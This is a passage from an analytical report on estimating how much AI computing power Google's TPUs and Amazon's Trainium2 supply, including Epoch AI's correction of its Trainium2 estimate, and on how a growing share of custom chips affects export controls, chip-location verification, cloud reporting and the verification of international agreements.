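| TPU v7 | 3% | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| **Average** | | **$4,400** | **0.92** | **$4,800** |

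Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended on 2 November. If accelerators made up 65% of that and Google bought 90% of them:

Google's spending: $20 billion × 0.65 × 0.90 = $11.7 billion

Chips: $11.7 billion ÷ $4,400 ≈ 2.66 million

Computing power: 2.66 million × 0.92 ≈ 2.4 million H100e

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for roughly the same twelve months also add up to about 2.4 million H100e.

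The inputs are uncertain, however. Analysts put Google's spending at $11–13 billion, and Epoch AI's price ranges for the four versions give an average price of $3,650 to $5,400. Combining the extremes gives:

Lowest: $11 billion ÷ $5,400 × 0.92 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Highest: $13 billion ÷ $3,650 × 0.92 ≈ 3.3 million H100e

Spending and price are unlikely to both be at their extremes. If their errors are independent, the range narrows to about 2.0–3.0 million.

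Most of this range comes from Broadcom's profit margin, which Epoch AI puts at 50 to 65%. The price is twice the production cost at a 50% margin and almost 2.9 times at 65%, so the same revenue implies 43% more chips at the lower margin. An error in the margin shifts the estimates for every TPU version in the same direction, so adding up more quarters doesn't cancel it out.

The range also leaves out errors in the assumed mix of chip versions. A dollar spent on v6e chips buys about three times as much computing power as one spent on v5p chips. If $1 billion of the spending had gone to v5p chips instead of v6e, total computing power would be about 6% lower. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% while adding only 5% more chips, because it had concluded that Google switches to new versions faster than Epoch had first assumed.

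### The Trainium2 correction

Because Amazon designs Trainium itself and doesn't sell it, no company's accounts show a comparable total. Epoch AI's first estimate relied mainly on data centres. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, started with two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite data and Amazon's statements suggested that these would hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. You and colleagues then assumed that the campuses held about half of all Trainium2s:

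1.3 million ÷ 0.5 = 2.6 million

They settled on 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

The assumption of one half was a compromise. The campuses could not hold all the chips, because Anthropic already had some Trainium capacity before they opened and Amazon used chips for its own services. But Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had grown 150% in a single quarter as the campuses came online, which suggested that they held more than half of the rental fleet.

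In early 2025, Morgan Stanley had published a lower estimate. It expected production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year, based on the packaging capacity that TSMC had set aside. You et al. thought this was too low because the two campuses alone seemed to hold 1.3 million. In a note in its data, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million.

On 5 February 2026, Amazon said that just over 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed". Epoch AI cut its estimate to match the following month.

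Two assumptions had been wrong. The Indiana campus probably had about 714,000 chips at the end of 2025, not the million Amazon had planned. You and colleagues had noted that the million chips might not all be running, but thought that Amazon had very likely obtained them. With about 320,000 chips in Mississippi, Epoch AI's later estimate for both campuses is 1.03 million. The campuses therefore held about 74% of all Trainium2s, compared with the 52% implied by the first estimate. Correcting the assumptions one at a time gives:

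First estimate: 1.3 million ÷ 0.52 = 2.5 million

With the new campus count: 1.03 million ÷ 0.52 ≈ 2.0 million

With the new share as well: 1.03 million ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.4 million

The two errors were about equally important. Better campus data would not have been enough for an accurate count, because outsiders still had to guess how many chips were outside the campuses. Epoch AI's revised data-centre model gives an estimate of 1.9 million chips (range 1.3 to 2.7 million), a third more than Amazon disclosed.

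Morgan Stanley's packaging estimate of 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025 was much closer. SemiAnalysis estimated that Amazon made a quarter as many in 2024 as in 2025, which would bring the two-year total to just under 1.4 million. Morgan Stanley's estimate was only one forecast, though, and its accuracy may have been partly luck.

Amazon's disclosure isn't completely clear either. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the number probably applies to early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for this. TechCrunch's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab* gives 1.4 million as the total for all three Trainium generations, which would mean fewer Trainium2s. Amazon's earnings statement is stronger evidence because it names Trainium2 specifically.

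The mistake amounted to 1.1 million chips, or about 0.74 million H100e. The world total at the time was more than 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Correcting the mistake lowered that total by only about 5%, but it cut the share held by Amazon's Trainium2 from roughly 11% to under 7%.

### What will become harder to count

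Broadcom's accounts were easier to interpret in 2024 because it had only two large customers for custom accelerators, Google and Meta. Meta disclosed its payments to Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, so Epoch AI could subtract them and attribute the rest to Google. Broadcom now also supplies OpenAI and sells TPUs for Anthropic, and it doesn't publish how much each customer spends. HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom chip revenue to fall from around 90% in 2025 to 78% in 2026.

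The same error in Google's share changes the TPU estimate by a larger percentage when that share is smaller. An error of five percentage points changes the estimate by about 6% if Google's true share is 90%, and by 10% if it is 50%. The error affects the world total less, because money wrongly attributed to Google was still spent on someone else's chips. The total changes only if those chips cost more or less per H100e than TPUs.

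Adding design partners also makes it harder to count chips from supplier revenue. Broadcom's revenue doesn't include the TPUs that MediaTek helps make. Marvell's revenue is hard to split by customer because the company works on chips for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to 李. Suppliers also report less revenue per chip as Google does more of the work itself. If Google bought the memory for a $12,000 TPU directly, Broadcom's price would fall to between $7,400 and $9,800, at the memory prices and mark-ups given earlier. An analyst who still divided Broadcom's revenue by $12,000 would miss 18 to 38% of the chips.

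Sales to outsiders can instead lead analysts to count too many chips. A TPU v7 in a finished rack costs about $25,000, so an analyst who divided rack revenue by the $12,000 that Google pays per chip would count more than twice the true number. Epoch AI plans to use an average price for all TPU customers once outside sales begin, but the contracts that set those prices are mostly private.

Capital spending also becomes a weaker check on estimates of Nvidia purchases. Epoch AI can compare its estimates for Meta and Microsoft with their total investment because both companies rely mainly on Nvidia. The comparison is less useful for Amazon, whose investment includes warehouses, and for Google, whose investment includes TPU data centres. Google invested about $18 billion more than Meta in 2025, but it probably spent much more than that difference on TPUs and the equipment and buildings around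 them. These figures are consistent with Google buying fewer Nvidia GPUs than Meta, but they don't give a precise number. As Meta and Microsoft install more of their own chips, their investment totals will become just as hard to interpret.

李 reports that Google's agreement with Broadcom provides for TPU revenue to rise each year until 2031, so JPMorgan doesn't take the TPU supply chain's lack of transparency as a sign of weak demand. A published schedule of that revenue would help outsiders estimate spending, but to estimate computing power they would still need prices and the mix of TPU versions.

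### Signals that work for any chip

Packaging and memory output can help outsiders check their accelerator counts because nearly all leading accelerators need both, whoever designs the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. If memory or packaging output grew much faster than estimated chip shipments, outsiders would have reason to suspect they had missed some accelerators.

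Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* compares the four designers' estimated component use with total supply each quarter. The comparison can show that the combined chip estimates are impossibly high. It is less useful for checking the split between designers, because Epoch AI calculates component use from its own estimates of chip production. An error that attributed some of Amazon's chips to Google could leave total demand almost unchanged.

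The computing power that a given amount of memory supports also varies by chip. A million gigabytes would supply 12,500 H100s, but only about 7,100 H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed. The same amount in TPU v7s would provide about 12,000 H100e, so the gap between the two Nvidia chips is larger than the gap between the H100 and Google's TPU v7. Packaging data will also cover fewer chips if designers move from TSMC to alternatives such as the Intel method planned for the TPU v8e.

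Power capacity gives a better estimate of total compute when the chip brand is unknown. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000 H100e.

Anthropic's compute is harder to estimate because the company uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. The estimate of its power capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. But uncertainty about the mix of chips has only a modest effect on the compute estimate. If Trainium2 made up 80% of Anthropic's power capacity instead of 20%, Epoch AI's estimate would fall from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e, or 15%.

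The scope of the power figure can matter more than the brand of chip. If a company's figure covers the whole site but an analyst assumes it covers only computing equipment, the analyst will overestimate the company's computing power by 10 to 70%. The chip's generation also matters, because a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs does much more arithmetic than a gigawatt of Blackwells.

Satellite images can help outsiders estimate the capacity of a large campus, but the Trainium2 case shows that they reveal little about chips elsewhere. Images and power data also lag sales, because chips are sold before they are installed. If installation takes one quarter, as Epoch AI assumes, a count based on working data centres at the end of 2025 would have been 20% below one based on sales, even if both were correct.

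The totals that chip owners publish are often the best check on outside estimates, although companies choose what to include unless a rule requires them to report. For example, Meta said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips but not how many of each model, so the figure gives only a rough idea of their computing power.

### How errors affect the world total

An error in the custom estimate changes the world total in proportion to the custom share:

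True total ÷ estimated total = 1 + c × (k − 1)

Here c is the estimated custom share of computing power, and k is the true amount of custom computing power divided by the estimate. The table assumes that the merchant estimate is correct. It compares the 23% custom share at the end of 2025 with a future share of 50%.

| True custom total compared with the estimate | Change in world total at 23% | Change in world total at 50% |
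|---|---|---|
| 44% lower, as with Trainium2 | −10% | −22% |
| 33% lower | −8% | −17% |
| 36% higher, as in the TPU revision | +8% | +18% |
| 50% higher | +12% | +25% |

The same error therefore has slightly more than twice the effect when custom chips supply half of the world's computing power. If the world total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a 25% error equals about three months of growth, which matters little for a long-term trend.

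The effect on estimates of the custom share is more serious. An estimated share of 50% would really be 60% if custom chips had 50% more computing power than outsiders thought, or 40% if they had a third less. Outsiders could then disagree about whether custom or merchant chips were ahead, even if they had counted every merchant chip correctly.

More custom programmes could reduce the error in the total, because estimates that are too high would partly offset those that are too low. Suppose five programmes of equal size supplied half of the world's computing power, and each estimate had a typical error of 40%. If the errors were independent, the error in the custom total would be 40% ÷ √5 ≈ 18%, and the error in the world total about 9%. If all five estimates were wrong by 40% in the same direction, the error in the world total would be 20%. The actual error would probably fall between 9%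 and 20%, because a wrong assumption about Broadcom's margin would affect the estimates for Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

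## What a mixed fleet means for rules that work through chips

Governments have an interest in counting chips because some of their rules on AI work through chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early statement of why. Anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model, but an accelerator is a physical object. Sastry and colleagues point to four properties:

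- Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- Chips are excludable, which means that a supplier or a government can keep them from a particular user.
- Computing power is quantifiable, so authorities can set limits and check reports against them.
- A few companies dominate key steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

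If custom chips make up half of the 2030 fleet, chip design will be less concentrated and outsiders will find it harder to measure computing power, but fabrication and lithography won't necessarily change.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) later questioned detectability for a different reason. They describe methods that reduce communication between groups of chips, often by a factor of up to 500. In one training run over the internet, the groups synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A developer could therefore spread a run over several sites, none of which would look like a frontier cluster. But the run would still need as many chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant and hyperscalers to keep their lead.

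### Export controls

US export controls depend on a chip's performance, whoever designed it. The Commerce Department's October 2023 rule scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

TPU v7: 4,614 × 8 ≈ 36,900

Trainium2: 1,300 × 8 ≈ 10,400

The rule's main threshold is 4,800, so both chips need a licence for export to China, as does an H100, which scores about 15,800. A company that ships its own chips to its data centre abroad is also exporting them, even though it sells nothing.

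Bills in Congress take the same approach. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that sets two performance thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Chips above the lower threshold would need an export licence, and companies could not send chips above the higher one to countries of concern at all.

Some rules assume that chips are sold, so they fit custom chips less well. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, and capped shipments at half of each chip's US sales. Lawfare calculates that China could still get nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's computing power in mid-2026. Such a cap can't be calculated for a chip that its designer keeps, because the chip has no US sales.

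Custom chips are less exposed to smuggling while they stay in their designer's data centres, because smugglers usually buy through companies that look like ordinary customers. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports that US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia products, on suspicion of moving chips to China. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have made deals worth more than $100 million each. A TPU in a Google building doesn't pass through a middleman like this, and a thief could do little with one without Google's software and networking equipment. Selling the chips to other companies weakens this protection, because the buyers then have to guard and account for them.

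A company that can't buy a custom chip may still be able to rent one. At the $1.60 an hour that SemiAnalysis assumed Anthropic pays for each TPU v7, $100 million would rent about 7,100 of them for a year, or about 16,000 H100e. The same money would buy about 2,700 GB200s, or 6,700 H100e, before any smuggler's mark-up. Renting is therefore a practical alternative, although a buyer would have the GPUs for longer than a year and a cloud company might charge a small or suspicious customer more.

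In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies have rented computing power, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* describes the rules as requiring a licence to send accelerators to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. A rule on shipments can do little about TPUs already running in the United States. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate the rental of computing power, so it would matter more in a fleet where the companies that rent out the chips also design many of them.

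### Location verification and other on-chip mechanisms

A chip can help prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Beijing or Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network may have caused the delay.

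*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) and the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund both report demonstrations on Nvidia H100s. Each custom chip design would need its own version of the software and a secure way to sign replies.

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips, but its sponsors have loosened it considerably. The original bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification within 180 days of enactment. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a version that did not require tracking technology, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

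Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a similar amendment to the annual defence bill in June. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives Commerce a year and lets it choose among on-site audits, company attestations, location pings and other methods. It also says that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or, for location checks, physical changes to hardware.

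The act was still a proposal on 3 December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would probably include it. But disputes over spending and Iran make the defence bill itself uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate isn't specific to this act.

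Nvidia has meanwhile begun to impose its own checks. On 30 November it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is a small program on the customer's servers that collects basic data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service Nvidia manages. The tool does not put a GPS device in the chip, and it cannot turn the chip off remotely.

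TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse it. If all 100,000 were GB200s, they would supply about 250,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world's computing power in mid-2026. The requirement should increase the tool's coverage, but most of the fleet belongs to companies the requirement doesn't apply to.

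Even if Nvidia put such software on every chip it has sold, the software would cover a smaller share of the fleet as custom chips spread. Nvidia's chips provided 65% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and four designers together provided over 90%. Suppose that in 2030 Nvidia has 40%, Google 30%, Amazon 8%, AMD 6%, OpenAI 5%, Meta 4%, Microsoft 3%, and Huawei and others the remaining 4%. Nvidia's software would then cover less than half of the fleet, and a government would have to include six designers to reach 90%. Six companies are still few enough to regulate, but a deal with Nvidia alone would no longer be enough.

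A mechanism built into the hardware would take longer to spread. If shipments double every year and every new chip has it from the start of 2029, it will cover 75% of the fleet at the end of 2030. If only Nvidia adopts it and supplies half of the computing power shipped in those two years, the mechanism will cover about 38%.

Other chip designers may already have much of the technology for tracking location. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its TPUs across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet presumably keeps that information to itself. Nvidia can pressure its customers to share theirs, and it reportedly makes monitoring a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking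 of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. When a chip's designer also owns it, no outside seller can set such a condition, so the pressure has to come from the government.

### Whether any bill reaches chips that are never sold

Huizenga's text covers chips sent abroad, even if their designer never sells them, but excludes chips in the United States. If Google sent TPUs to its own data centre in Europe, it would have to show that nobody had diverted them. A US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of its chips could do this by attesting that it had accounted for them all, if Commerce accepted that method.

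| Measure | Stage in early December 2026 | What it acts on | Chips that stay in their owner's US data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Proposed | Chips exported or transferred abroad | Not covered |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Proposed | Exports, re-exports and transfers abroad | Not covered |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposed | Remote use by Chinese companies | Covered, if at all, only when such a company rents them |
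| MATCH Act | Proposed | Chipmaking equipment | Not covered |
| Representative Bill Foster's licensing bill | Planned for 2027 | Operation of advanced GPUs | Possibly covered |

Foster's plan goes furthest. He wants to require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A licence to operate doesn't depend on a sale or an export, so it could apply to a TPU in Iowa as easily as to an H100 in Malaysia. But Foster hasn't published the text of his plan, and if it covered only GPUs, it would leave out the custom half of the fleet.

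The technical objections to such a bill are weaker than the industry has suggested. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Tracking a chip is much easier than stopping it from running without a licence.

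### Reporting and customer checks by cloud providers

Sastry and colleagues also suggest that governments require cloud providers and AI developers to report how much computing power they use for training. Cloud providers can support this by verifying their customers' identities. A shift to custom chips could make reporting easier to organise by raising the five hyperscalers' share of the world's computing power, which was 71% at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the US government could require reports from each of them. They also have permanent compliance staff, which a small GPU cloud may lack.

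But customer checks don't work when a company designs chips for its own use. If OpenAI rents Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, Nvidia knows what it sold, Microsoft knows who is using the chips, and OpenAI knows what they are running. An inspector can compare the three companies' records. Google, by contrast, trains Gemini on TPUs that it designs and owns. Broadcom and TSMC know roughly how many chips they delivered, but not what the chips are doing.

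A developer could also avoid a reporting threshold by splitting one training run among several cloud providers, so that each sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues warn that this would be hard to detect unless the providers share information, and that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. A mixed fleet makes splitting somewhat more expensive, because a developer using both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium would have to adapt its software to each. That would deter a small developer more than Anthropic, which already uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs.

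Regulators can easily find the hyperscalers because they are so large, but their size also makes them hard to overrule. Lawmakers removed from the previous defence bill a provision that would have put US buyers ahead of foreign ones. Roll Call reports that the provision had support from both parties but that Nvidia opposed it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have comparable resources, and governments also rent computing from them. A regulator that depends on these companies for its information and its servers may struggle to challenge what they report.

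Nvidia currently acts as an additional check on smaller clouds. It asks them to guarantee that restricted companies won't use its chips remotely, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC, according to World Journal. Nvidia has no such role for TPUs or Trainium, so Google and Amazon would have to check their own customers, and each would lose revenue by turning one away.

### Verifying an international agreement

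Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how much computing power either could use for training. Inspectors would need to know how many chips each side had, where they were and what they were running. An international chip registry, one of the ideas Sastry and colleagues list, could track the number and location of chips in much the same way for every design. Monitoring what a chip runs is harder, because the method depends on the chip's hardware and software.

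If one chip dominated, inspectors could buy samples, take them apart and develop one set of tools. But they can't buy Amazon's Trainium on the open market, and Amazon would have good commercial reasons not to hand over its designs. They would face the same problem in China, where Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and ByteDance have their own chips. Each new generation would require more work, and OpenAI alone plans one almost every year from 2028.

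The variety of designs also makes it harder to write a fair limit. One proposal from Sastry and colleagues would cap computing power by restricting the links between chips. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs with its fastest links, Amazon's largest Trainium3 system joins 144 chips, and Google's TPU 8t pod joins 9,600. A limit of 100 chips per fast-linked group would leave Nvidia's rack intact but break up Google's pod. Nvidia's customers could still connect many racks through slower networks, so negotiators would have to limit those networks too.

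One advantage of having several designs is that if someone found a way to fake the reports from one company's chips, the reports from the others would still be reliable. Inspectors can also measure a site's electricity use, count its racks and seal its doors without knowing much about the chips. They can use these methods to confirm that a site's size matches what was declared, but not to tell whether its chips are training a new model or serving users.

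Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the act could give treaty inspectors a useful starting point. The act would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, also objects to the act's "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The record would be less useful for a mostly custom American fleet, because it would leave out chips that stayed in the United States.

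### Points of control common to all chips

Custom chips don't free their designers from the companies that make the hardware. The table compares the main suppliers with data-centre owners.

| Point of control | Main companies | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC | Nearly all accelerators except Huawei's | Can't recall or track chips after delivery |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most accelerators, whoever designed them | Misses chips without high-bandwidth memory, such as Groq's |
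| Chipmaking equipment | ASML, Tokyo Electron | Future factories | Slow, and aimed mainly at China |
| Data centres | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Chips already installed, of any design | The owners control the evidence |

TSMC is the strongest single point of control because it knows who ordered the silicon and how much it delivered. A government could require it to report both for custom and merchant chips. But Huizenga's text exempts companies that only fabricate chips. TSMC is also based in Taiwan, so Washington would need Taiwan's cooperation or would have to use its power over US technology. A foundry can also be wrong about where its silicon ends up. For example, some of Huawei's past Ascend chips contained silicon made by TSMC.

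Memory makers could provide a second count to compare with TSMC's. They would know how much high-bandwidth memory they had sold and to whom, though the amount in each chip varies. Two of the three main suppliers are South Korean and the other is American, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the market outside China, though it would not cover Chinese memory makers.

Controls on chipmaking equipment apply earlier in the supply chain. The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of certain lithography and etching tools and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States acted alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The act could limit Huawei's chips and those of Chinese cloud companies equally, but it would not oversee an American company's use of its own chips.

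All three kinds of supplier can affect only chips they haven't yet delivered. If deliveries stopped for all of 2030, a fleet that had been doubling every year would end the year at half the size it would otherwise have reached, and one that had been growing by 40% a year would end it at 71%. In both cases, the chips already delivered would keep running unless the companies that operate them shut them down or someone cut off their power.

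### Whether leverage weakens or moves

The best argument that governments lose leverage is that, with a mixed fleet, many of the largest projects no longer buy their chips from an independent seller. A government that wants to restrict an Nvidia customer can act through Nvidia, which can refuse a sale, demand information or withhold support. For a company that designs, owns and uses its own chips, the only comparable suppliers are the manufacturers, and they don't know what happens to the chips after delivery. Kryś and colleagues also think governments could lose some of their ability to detect and shut down training, though their reason is that developers can spread it over many sites or contributors.

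The opposing argument is that leverage moves to foundries and data-centre owners. TPUs depend as much as Nvidia GPUs do on TSMC, scarce memory and large data centres with hundreds of megawatts of power. Of the three concentrated steps that Sastry and colleagues name, only design becomes more competitive. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, makes a related argument for the MATCH Act, which he considers critical to keeping the American and allied lead in chipmaking. His argument is about China's factories, not custom chips, but controls on chipmaking work the same way whoever designs the accelerators.

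The second argument is stronger when the aim is to keep chips from China. Chips in hyperscalers' own data centres are harder to smuggle, performance thresholds already apply to them, and Congress is considering a bill to close the rental gap. The first argument is stronger when the aim is to oversee American developers, because none of the pending bills covers a company that trains a model on its own chips in its own US data centre. A larger custom share would therefore leave regulators more dependent on what that company chose to tell them. A law requiring owners to report and admit inspectors would give regulators back much of the leverage they lost, and it would also apply to Nvidia's GPUs in the same buildings.
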